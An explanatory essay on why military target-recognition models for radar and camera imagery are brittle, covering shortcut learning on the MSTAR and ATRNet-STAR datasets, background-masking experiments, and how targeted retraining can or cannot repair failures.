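# Can more comprehensive and targeted training fix brittle military recognition systems?

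## What brittleness means in military recognition systems

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find objects of military interest, such as tanks, missile launchers or ships, in sensor images and classify them. Engineers have worked on it for about fifty years, and armed forces want it because their satellites, aircraft and drones collect more imagery than analysts can examine. The software is now usually a trained model, or recogniser, which learns from thousands of examples whatever distinguishes tanks from trucks. Recognisers tend to do well on images that resemble their examples, but often do much worse when the viewing angle, the weather, the background or the target itself changes. Engineers and officers call this weakness brittleness. The usual proposal for fixing it is more training, with more images, more varied images, or images of the kind that the recogniser got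 wrong. People who build, buy and study these systems disagree about how much this can help.

### How engineers build a recogniser

To build a recognition system, people first label a collection of images by drawing a box around each object and recording its class. These labels are the only standard of truth used in training. Good labels are scarce even outside the military. Todd Myers, automation lead at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Breaking Defense that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data".

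Most current recognisers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network gives each image a score for every class. The training procedure compares these scores with the image's label and adjusts every weight slightly to raise the score of the correct class. It goes through the whole collection of images many times. Nobody enters rules such as "tanks have turrets", so the weights come to reflect whatever separates the classes in the collection, which can include cues outside the object, such as the ground around a vehicle.

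The finished recogniser outputs a class and a confidence. In the common arrangement, the scores z₁ to z_K for K classes become shares that add up to one, by the formula

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The system's answer is the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "tank", "truck" and "launcher" give shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the output is "tank" with about 94% confidence. Because the shares always add up to 100%, a vehicle of a type missing from the training data still gets one of the known names, sometimes with high confidence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute's magazine, Jatho and Kroll (2022) call the output in such cases "knowledgeless, baseless guidance".

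Engineers measure the recogniser's accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that they almost always draw the test set at random from the same samples as the training set. A test score of 95% therefore predicts accuracy on images from the same source, taken in the same way, but is of little use for predicting accuracy on images from a different sensor over a different country.

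A complete recognition system can fail at more than one stage. In the classical design for radar images, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993, the first stage discards empty background, the second separates real targets from natural clutter, and the third identifies what remains. Researchers now usually group the first two stages as detection and call the third classification. A system can miss a target, report one that isn't there, or misidentify one it has found, and a single accuracy figure may combine all three errors.

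Three kinds of sensor supply most of the images. A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it fails in darkness, cloud and smoke. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so the same vehicle looks different with its engine running than it does after a cold night. Serbian troops exploited this reliance on heat in 1999 by putting pans of warm water in their decoys. Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image, by day or night and through cloud. A SAR image shows the pattern of surfaces that returned the pulses to the antenna. To an untrained eye, a tank looks like a handful of bright points in grainy noise, and the points rearrange when the turret turns or the radar's angle changes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey of the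 field, warn that methods developed for ordinary photographs do not always transfer to SAR without adaptation.

### Operating conditions, distribution shift and brittleness

An operating condition is one combination of sensor, angle, scene, weather and target state, all of which change the image. A tank in open desert, imaged by a SAR antenna at a depression angle (the angle below the horizontal) of 15 degrees, is in one operating condition, and the same tank under a camouflage net is in another. Researchers use the term "standard operating conditions" when the test images closely match the training images, and "extended operating conditions" when the two differ in some stated way, such as in depression angle alone.

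Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the images developers used to train a system and those it receives in use. As the term is used here, the probability of a given image x changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), but its correct label y does not, P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x). For example, a tank seen from above is still a tank, even if the training collection held hardly any views from above. If an army captured the tank and used it against its former owners, however, the image would stay the same but whether "hostile" was the correct label would change. Training on more pictures of tanks, however many, would not help with that change.

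Recognition errors also differ from errors caused by outdated records. On 28 February 2026, US missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The main intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to officials cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site was in a tool with no link to that database. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* lists over-reliance on AI among the investigators' findings, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, but the over-reliance was that some officers expected a data-fusion platform to catch outdated entries. None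 of the reporting describes a model mistaking an image of a school for an image of a barracks.

Journalists and officers most often borrow their definition of brittleness from Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot. In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020), she calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". She was writing about cars and medicine, not weapons, and her examples are snow that hides part of a lane marking and a branch that covers part of a traffic sign.

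Lohn, then at Georgetown University, argues that calling a component brittle implies both that it works very well within some bounds and that it breaks readily outside them. He doubts that either is true of neural networks. His evidence is civilian too. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the best models of 2020 still misclassified more than one image in a hundred. He calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to reach even the lowest reliability level in aviation, one failure in a thousand hours. He doubts the second claim because accuracy in his experiments declined gradually as the images became less like the training data, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of people.

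The gradual decline matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with data. If it holds for military imagery, a recogniser trained on images at depression angles of 15 and 30 degrees should remain usable at 20, and developers need not collect images at every angle. If accuracy drops sharply instead, they cannot safely skip angles. We cannot tell from Lohn's photographs which happens with radar images of vehicles, because a small change of angle can alter a radar image considerably.

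### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example of brittleness comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recogniser first performed well in perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

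Simpson was speaking at a public event, and no published report supports the figures. He did not give the number of images, the number of classes or the accuracy before the change. The sensor, the angle and the number of targets all changed at once, in what Defense One called a "subtle tweak", and Simpson's account does not show which of them lowered the accuracy. The number of targets alone could explain much of the drop. If the recogniser had learned to report one missile per image and the new images held four each, it would find only a quarter of them, even if it misidentified none. Simpson's remarks neither suggest nor exclude this, and the remedy would be quite different from the remedy for an unfamiliar angle. Later retellings have made the story sound firmer than it was. A 2026 Air Force Times article says the recogniser scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas the original report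 describes a test of an experimental program. The article sets the story beside Pentagon figures showing that the Maven targeting system is less accurate in bad weather.

The recogniser's confidence worried Simpson more than its low accuracy. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", he said. A recogniser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Simpson's sentence has two readings, and the calibration was very poor on both. He may have meant that the average stated confidence was 90%, which is 65 percentage points above the actual accuracy of 25%. Or he may have meant that the recogniser gave a confident answer in 90% of cases. Since only 25% of all answers were right, at least 65 in every 100 would then have been both confident and wrong.

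The training procedure gives reason to expect this. Training raises the score of the correct class on the training images, and no step in the ordinary procedure lowers the scores when a later image is unlike all of them. Engineers can check and correct calibration on a test set, but if that set comes from the same samples as the training set, the correction is only known to hold for those samples. An operator who sees "missile, 90%" then has no warning that the conditions have changed. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that scores 98% on a set of test scenarios where a trained human scores 88%, and ask whether a soldier under fire would question its answer or simply pull the trigger. A confidence figure that fell when the images became unfamiliar would give the soldier some reason to hesitate, but the figure in Simpson's account apparently did not fall.

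### What "the right training data" promises

The result was "not the algorithm's fault", Simpson said; "we fed it the wrong training data". Other officers have reasoned similarly. Whitty (2022), a Marine lieutenant colonel, observes in *The Battle with Data* that many AI systems prove fragile when their data is scarce or tainted. Gen. Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, the US Army's modernisation headquarters, went further in a 2021 radio interview quoted by Jatho and Kroll. He imagined a tank gunner who must name 90% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards to qualify for the seat. "With the right training data and right training", he said, he could not imagine failing to get an algorithm above that mark. A human would still decide whether the algorithm's answer was right before firing.

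Statements like these run together three claims that need different evidence.

A recogniser is repaired if retraining removes a specific failure. For example, developers might find that it fails on near-vertical views, add labelled near-vertical images to the training data, retrain it, and test it on near-vertical images they kept out of training. This targeted retraining has worked if accuracy rises on the held-out images without falling in conditions where it was already good.

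Coverage is the claim that people can list enough of the relevant operating conditions and collect images of them. Whether this is true depends mostly on budgets, access and how many ways a target can look, and less on machine learning. Conditions also combine, so ten settings each for sensor, angle, background, weather and state of the target already make 100,000 combinations, and a collector needs labelled images of at least a useful share of them.

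A recogniser generalises if training makes it work in conditions that nobody listed. Researchers test this by training it on all but one condition and measuring its accuracy on the one left out. If adding images of snow improves accuracy in fog, with no fog in the training data, then training on one condition has carried over to another.

If an armed force relied on repair alone, each new condition would have to cause an error before anyone could correct it. Repair and coverage together could be enough, even for a recogniser that learned nothing beyond its examples, because few unfamiliar conditions would remain. A recogniser that generalised would not need complete coverage. Most of the argument over brittleness is about which of these routes is possible, and the people who doubt that more data can fix the problem do not all doubt the same part of the remedy.

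Hardly anyone denies outright that training can repair brittle systems. Simpson's diagnosis implies that the right training images would have fixed the problem. That is plausible, but he described no retraining or second test, so it remains a guess. Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency, told Breaking Defense that her agency lets analysts mark a system's outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that a model with this feedback "becomes very strong" over time, but she offered no measurements. Even Jatho and Kroll accept that models trained on a particular image distortion, such as noise in a video feed, can approach or exceed human performance on it.

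There is much more doubt about coverage. Cummings describes engineers who encounter a branch across a road sign and say they need more examples of branches across signs. She grants that this is one answer, but asks how much of such "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" is practical or even possible. Collecting data is harder for militaries than for car makers. As Defense One explains, they may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little from any other angle, and Russian or Chinese missile launchers are not readily found on public streets. The officials in the Breaking Defense article raise the related problem of quality, since data may be mislabelled or falsified by an enemy. Without specialists who know the subject, Frincke warned, the system may give "a mechanical answer" that lacks the accuracy its users want. Their complaint is about careless data collection, and it leaves open whether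 careful collection would succeed.

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) says that no one can list every way these systems will fail. Conflict is harsh, changeable and adversarial, he argues, and autonomous systems that depend on data will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, described a similar problem in 2026. He told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Developers can foresee camouflage, but they cannot list in advance every form it will take.

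The weakness in Holland Michel's argument is that it addresses whether such failures occur but not how often, which a buyer also needs to know. His description fits both a recogniser that fails unpredictably on one image in ten thousand and one that fails on three in four. An armed force might accept the first and withdraw the second from use. Whether added data can move a system from the second failure rate towards the first has to be measured.

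Views differ most on generalisation. Jatho and Kroll say that, in experiments on civilian photographs, training on one type of distortion did not improve performance on any other. They add that models lose accuracy even on new test sets from the same source as the old ones, whereas people do not. If the same is true of military recognisers, Murray's 90% on flash cards would give little assurance about the view from a moving tank through rain. Cummings attributes the problem to how networks learn. In her account, a network learns mathematical relationships associated with a label, not a way of perceiving that would hold up under uncertainty. Her later article, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, blames a "fundamental lack of contextual reasoning". Yet when Defense One asked her about Simpson's test, she attributed brittleness to training data with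 too much of one vantage point and too little of the others. The two explanations can both be true. More pictures from the missing angles could correct an unbalanced collection, but a model that cannot reason about context might still fail in the next condition its training did not cover, however many pictures it has had.

Lohn's gradual decline is evidence against the bleakest version of this view, since a model with no ability to generalise would not degrade smoothly. In the 2026 revision of their survey, Zhou and colleagues say a SAR recogniser should handle unseen imaging conditions, new target types and unfamiliar sensors, among other things. They acknowledge that deployment in real operational environments "remains challenging", and ask for larger, high-quality datasets and fairer, more comprehensive benchmarks. The benchmarks matter as much as the data, because a test set drawn from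 the training samples cannot show whether the extra images helped anywhere else. Pfaff (2026), in a US Army War College monograph on command systems, a different kind of software, argues that past performance is not enough to evaluate systems that work probabilistically and often opaquely. The problem is at least narrower for recognisers, because testers can keep every image of a chosen condition out of training and then count the errors on those images.

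## What a recogniser learns instead of the target

A recogniser can score well without having learned what the target looks like. If every tank in a training collection stands on gravel and every truck on grass, a network can sort the images by the ground alone. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut because it does well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. In one of their civilian examples, a network recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach. Another network, which seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans, had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Researchers have found the same fault in radar recognisers of military vehicles, and it limits how much extra training images can help.

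### How training rewards a shortcut

The gravel and grass example comes from Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, and a simplified version of it can be worked through by hand. Reduce each image to two cues. The vehicle cue v is +1 if the vehicle looks like a tank and −1 if it looks like a truck. The ground cue g is +1 for gravel and −1 for grass. The network computes

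s = a·v + c·g

and answers "tank" if s is positive. Suppose that noise makes the vehicle cue wrong in one training image out of ten, while the ground cue is never wrong.

Training starts with both weights, a and c, at zero. For each image, the procedure changes them in proportion to

(1 − p)·y·v for a, and (1 − p)·y·g for c,

where y is the label (+1 for tank, −1 for truck) and p is the share that the network currently gives to the correct class. The two expressions have the same form, and neither contains anything to mark v as the vehicle and g as mere ground. Since g always agrees with the label, every image raises c. The images with a misleading vehicle cue lower a. So c stays ahead of a throughout, and whenever the cues conflict, the ground decides the answer. The network gets every training image right. On ground that has nothing to do with the type of vehicle, it is right half the time,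 although the vehicle cue alone would have been right nine times in ten.

A test set drawn at random from the same collection cannot reveal this shortcut, because its tanks stand on gravel too. A network that used only the ground would score 100% on it and appear better than one that used only the vehicle, which would score 90%. A larger test set would only measure the two scores more precisely.

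Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fitted these images: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it did well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. A network's design can therefore rule out some shortcuts but not others, because filters that respond to the texture of a vehicle can also respond to the texture of grass.

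### Two public collections of radar vehicle images

Most of the public evidence about vehicles in radar images comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a self-propelled howitzer and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle centred on a small square of grassland. In the standard test, developers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on those taken at 15 degrees, and modern networks score about 99%.

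*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies of SAR recognition still rely on this collection, and that most of its public images come from the same location. More seriously, Peng and colleagues report that all the images of one type of vehicle often share the same background. The details of the collection that might explain this are not public.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A drone-mounted radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, including 13 cars and 15 trucks, in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. It used depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, two radar bands and four polarisations (orientations of the radio waves sent and received). The vehicles are off-centre in their images, and in the city, factory and woodland scenes buildings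 or trees sometimes hide part of them. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct. The collection contains no military vehicles, so its results apply to military recognition only by analogy, though the sensor is of the same kind.

### Accuracy with the vehicle removed

A recogniser that relied on the vehicle could only guess once the vehicle was removed from the image. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this on both collections. The paper is a single-author preprint with public code, and its main results come from one type of network, ConvNeXt-Small.

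Shaya placed a square over each vehicle and trained separate networks on four kinds of input: the full image, the background with the square blacked out, the square with everything outside it blacked out, and a map of which pixels were visible, with no radar image. The map tested whether the vehicle's position in the frame revealed its type. Within each experiment the square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal the vehicle's length. Shaya tested each network on the same kind of input it was trained on, and every figure is the average of three training runs.

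| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Map of visible pixels | not needed (vehicles centred) | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR background test blacked out a 96-pixel-wide square in a 128-pixel-wide image, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground visible. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly in almost three out of four cases. Accuracy was nearly the same, 74.9%, with a 64-pixel square, which suggests that the information was spread throughout the ground and not just next to the vehicle.

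The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is more surprising, because that collection has five scenes and its builders knew about the flaw in MSTAR. The standard test probably explains much of it. The builders randomly assigned 70% of all images to training and 30% to testing, and they acknowledge that they did not move the vehicles often, because of time and cost. Images of the same parked vehicle, taken in several polarisations and from many directions, therefore appear in both training and testing. A network can then identify a vehicle by its parking place, and having five scenes does not prevent this if each type of vehicle has its own spot in each scene.

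For the last column, Shaya trained the network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on the city, factory and woodland. Accuracy on full images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. As in the example of the tanks and trucks, the network did better with the background hidden. Its accuracy rose by eight points overall and improved in each of the three new scenes. The ground alone had allowed 75.6% accuracy in the training scenes but was almost useless in the new ones. A network pretrained on radar images had the same problem.

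However, eight points is a small part of a 74-point fall. The accuracy of the network shown "only" the vehicle also fell steeply, from 94.7% to 30.8%. One reason may be that its input still included ground around the vehicle. The square on ATRNet-STAR was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of a typical square was ground. The new scenes also change the image of the vehicle itself, because a building's radar shadow can cover it and echoes from a nearby tree can overlap it.

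Conversely, the background-only images may have contained some information about the vehicle, because the end of its radar shadow may have stuck out beyond the square. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle on flat ground casts a shadow about 3.7 times as long as the vehicle is high. The drop to 6.9% in new scenes suggests that this information did not help the network much, at least on ATRNet-STAR.

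On MSTAR the effect has been known for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with showing that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared ground. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. The same year, F. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, without vehicle or shadow, and it scored over 40%. That is well below Shaya's 73.3%, but the networks and the masking were different. Belloni and colleagues reported in 2021 that removing the ground cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%.

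Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of an image contributed to a network's decision. They divided the images into vehicle, shadow and surrounding ground, replaced these parts with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each part added to the score for the correct class. This average is called the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Across eight networks, the ground contributed between 27% and 50% of the decision. The network with the best test score, 98.2%, relied most on the ground, which contributed 50%, while the vehicle contributed 27%. Another network relied more on the vehicle (53%) than on the ground (27%) but scored 97.2%, so choosing between the two by test score would have favoured the one that relied less on the vehicle.

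A shortcut can even come from how someone prepared the image files. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that in the display versions of some MSTAR images, the ground around one armoured vehicle was much brighter than the ground around a howitzer. A network trained on these versions scored 97.2%. The same network scored 65.3% when they balanced the contrast of the test images. After training on balanced images as well, it reached 88.5%, which is probably a better measure than 97.2% of what it had learned about the vehicles.

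### Changes that leave the shortcut intact

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on ATRNet-STAR under several kinds of distribution shift. The table gives the best score for each shift and, for comparison, the score of a single design, ConvNeXt.

| What changes | Training images | Test images | Best network | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | random 70% | remaining 30% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
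| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Polarisation | one | the other three | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 33.6% | 16.5% |
| Direction of view around the vehicle | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 29.0% | 21.1% |

The best networks lost between 7 and 12 points when tested on a new band or polarisation, and more than 60 when tested on a new scene or viewing direction. The size of the training set cannot explain the gap, since the polarisation test had about 24,000 training images and the scene test about 20,000. No network in the comparison came close to handling a new scene or direction reliably, although scores near 30% are still more than ten times better than guessing among 40 types, and confusing two small cars counts as much as mistaking a car for a truck.

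Liu and colleagues conclude that the best networks handle changes of band and polarisation very effectively, but Shaya's results suggest a more cautious reading. When only the band or polarisation changes, the same vehicles stand in the same scenes and the radar views them from the same directions. Although the ground may look somewhat different in the new band, much of its pattern could survive, and the networks could still use it as a shortcut. A background-only test under these two shifts would show how much of the 85% to 89% depends on the vehicle. Shaya ran that test only for the random split and the change of scene.

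The table also suggests a possible cause of the failure in the Air Force test that Simpson described. He did not say whether his sensors were radars, but if they were, the new viewing angle would be a more likely cause than the new sensor.

### Training data that break the link

Adding more images from the same collection does not remove a shortcut. In the tank and truck example, ten times as many images from the same two sites would still show every tank on gravel, and training would keep increasing the weight given to the ground. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), a study of civilian image networks, a large enough collection usually makes a single easy cue insufficient, so the network has to combine several. The exception is a collection whose images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues go further, saying that shortcuts survive even when a dataset grows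 by orders of magnitude, because large real-world collections also contain systematic biases.

Suppose instead that the developers photograph half of the vehicles on ground chosen at random. The ground then agrees with the label in three images out of four, and the vehicle cue, as before, in nine out of ten. If the two cues err independently, training settles on weights equal to the logarithm of each cue's odds of being right:

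a = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, c = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1.

The network now relies more on the vehicle than on the ground, and it is right 90% of the time on any ground, with no additional images. Its score on the original two sites drops from 100% to 90%, so a developer who looked only at the old test would think the change had made the network worse. An armed force should therefore collect images of each type of vehicle on many kinds of ground, and in many places on each, even if that means fewer images in total.

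Parking real vehicles in many places is expensive, so researchers have tried changing the backgrounds of existing images on a computer. Geng and colleagues cut patches of ground, including roads, trees, buildings and car parks, from other images taken by the MSTAR radar. They pasted these around five types of MSTAR vehicle, using different patches for training and testing. Four networks trained on the original images scored 98% to 99.8% on original test images, but 39% to 55% when the ground around the test vehicles was replaced. After training on vehicles with replaced ground, they scored 87% to 97.5%. Giving each training vehicle two different backgrounds raised this to between 92.5% and 98.4%. The improvement therefore carried over to patches that weren't used in training, though these were of the same general kinds and came from the same radar.

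Peng and colleagues found carry-over from backgrounds that were not even realistic. For each training image they made a copy that kept the vehicle and its shadow but replaced the ground with blank space or random noise. The network then had to minimise

L = ½(L_original + L_copy) + λ·D,

where the first two terms are the classification errors on the original and the copy, D is the difference between the network's internal features for the two images, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The network can reduce D only by making its features depend less on the ground. Before this treatment, six networks lost between 48 and 73 percentage points when real ground from elsewhere replaced the original. Afterwards the largest loss was 4.8 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed, with a fall of 1.3 points at most.

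The repair was weaker against a different change to the ground. When Peng and colleagues kept the original ground but made it 3 decibels brighter relative to the vehicle, three of the treated networks, all general designs for photographs, still lost 17 to 22 points. Three networks designed for radar lost less than 5. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to remove the brightness cue by giving all ten vehicles a similar contrast with the ground. The ground then contributed less to the decision, but large networks still used its texture.

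A seemingly simpler method is to cut out the vehicle and train on that alone. Its success depends on how the outline is drawn. When Peng and colleagues used outlines made from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, new ground had no effect. But drawing such an outline requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image. A user in the field would have to rely on automatically drawn outlines, and with those the network lost 41 points on new ground, almost as much as some untreated networks.

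Published results also conflict on whether cut-outs help in the ordinary MSTAR test. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), Dong, Han and colleagues found that two networks became less accurate as the images included more background, and were most accurate on the vehicle alone. In *IRASNet* (2024), accuracy fell significantly when the networks had only the vehicle and its shadow. The ordinary test is a poor way to settle this, because the ground in its images still helps to identify the vehicle. A buyer should care more about new scenes, where Shaya's vehicle-only networks gained 8 points, than about familiar conditions, where they lost 0.6 and 3.5.

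None of these remedies has come close to making recognition reliable when the scene really changes. The best official score on that test, 33.6%, went to a network called HDANet. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) describes how HDANet's training uses outlines of the vehicles to keep the ground from shaping the features it learns. The other networks that worked from ordinary image brightness scored between 13% and 22%, so attention to the vehicle probably helped. But 33.6% is far below the 90% or more that networks reach on pasted ground. Pasting leaves the vehicle's own echoes untouched, while a real factory or wood can hide part of the vehicle or mix other echoes with its own. A network trained on pasted ground may learn to ignore the ground, but it gets no practice at recognising a vehicle half hidden by trees.

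## Retraining on a known failure

If a recogniser fails on vehicles half hidden by trees, the obvious remedy is to collect images of such vehicles and train on them. This targeted retraining usually improves performance on the kind of image added. It is harder to find out whether it also helps with other kinds, and whether it worsens performance in conditions the recogniser could already handle.

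### The repair loop

Suppose a recogniser names 92% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 30% in snow. Snow makes up 10% of its images, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 30% = 85.8%. Developers retrain it on snow images, and its accuracy in snow rises to 80%. If its accuracy in clear weather stays the same, its overall accuracy rises to 90.8%. The overall gain equals the share of snow images multiplied by the improvement in snow, here 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. In a winter campaign with snow in 60% of the images, the same retraining would raise overall accuracy by 30 points, from 54.8% to 84.8%. These results don't measure accuracy in fog, because neither the added images nor the test included any.

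The loop starts with finding the failure. Developers can't easily tell from an overall score of 85.8% that the recogniser is wrong seven times out of ten in snow. They find out by sorting the errors by condition, or from operators' complaints. The recogniser's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, as Simpson's account showed.

Next, the developers have to identify which condition causes the errors, which is hard because snow changes several things at once. It covers the ground, hides parts of the vehicle, fills the air with flakes and often comes with poor light. If the errors come from snow lying on the vehicles, but the developers photograph clean vehicles on white ground, they will have spent their budget on the wrong images. They can prevent this with a small experiment, by photographing the same vehicle with and without snow on it, on both bare and white ground, to see which change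 causes the errors. After the Air Force test, a team that retrained on near-vertical images of single missiles might have fixed the errors caused by the viewing angle and still had most of the failure.

Then someone must collect and label examples, and a careless collection can create a new shortcut. Suppose that nine out of ten vehicles in the new snow images are tanks, perhaps because a tank unit held the winter exercise, and that a vehicle's appearance indicates the right class nine times out of ten. When a truck that looks like a truck appears in snow, its appearance gives odds of nine to one for "truck", but the snow gives odds of nine to one for "tank". These odds cancel out, so the network can only guess. Each class therefore needs roughly the same number of snow images.

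The developers now mix the new images with old ones. Engineers call the reuse of old images replay. In each round, the training procedure tries to reduce

L = r·L_old + (1 − r)·L_new,

where L_old and L_new are the average errors on old and new images and r is the share of old images. With r = 0, nothing in the procedure protects what the network could do before. When Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, retrained a civilian network on noisy photographs, they left half of the photographs in each batch unaltered.

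The share of new images can probably be much smaller than half. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained civilian networks on a mixture of blurred photographs and photographs with impulse noise, which scatters stray bright pixels over the image. They tested the networks on impulse noise alone. The error stayed low unless the share of noisy training photographs was almost zero, presumably because networks can memorise rare examples. If the same is true of snow, developers can fill most of each batch with old images and still fix the failure.

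The team retraining a network must also decide how much of it to change. The early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, later layers combine these into parts and shapes, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each class. Retraining only the last layer needs few images and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. This is enough if the network already responds to the right features of a snow-covered tank but weights them wrongly. If snow hides the features the network relies on, the earlier layers have to change too, which takes more data and risks a greater loss of existing performance.

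The size of the training steps also matters. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network, starting with steps as small as the last ones in its original training. They got worse results when they trained a network on noise from scratch with large steps.

The last step is a retest on snow images that the network has not trained on. These should come from different places and days, or the network may recognise the parking place rather than the vehicle, as networks probably did on ATRNet-STAR. A small retest gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the network is right on 80 out of 100 snow images, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. The network also needs a retest in the old conditions, with more images because the losses to look for are smaller. In the snow example, a fall in clear-weather accuracy from 92% to 86.4% would cancel the overall gain. Measuring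 clear-weather accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 2,800 images.

### An Army trial with eight images

Labelled images from real operations are scarce. Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*, argue that armies must keep collecting and labelling them, because recognisers can't adapt to conditions or enemy tactics that are missing from their training data. They also warn that the collection could be catastrophic if it distracted soldiers from critical tasks. They therefore propose opportunistic sensing, which takes the data from things soldiers already do. For example, a soldier who fires a weapon or puts a marker on a map also indicates where a target probably is. Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon*, describes an Army Research Laboratory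 programme that applies the idea to target recognition for small arms.

US Army researchers tested the full process, from collecting examples to retraining, in a simulated mission with ten participants. The participants marked the video frames in which targets first appeared and, in a short review afterwards, marked where the targets were in those frames. The researchers then used these examples of a new class of target to retrain the recogniser, which had originally been trained on one class.

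Retraining on as few as eight images gave the recogniser an average precision of 85.6 out of 100 on new test images. Average precision combines the share of targets the recogniser finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A report counted as correct here if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Ten minutes of retraining gave a score of 58.3, which the researchers considered good but is well below the best result. They also produced 192 times as many training images by covering parts of the originals at random. This improved the ratio of hits to false alarms, and the recogniser handled small and partly hidden targets better.

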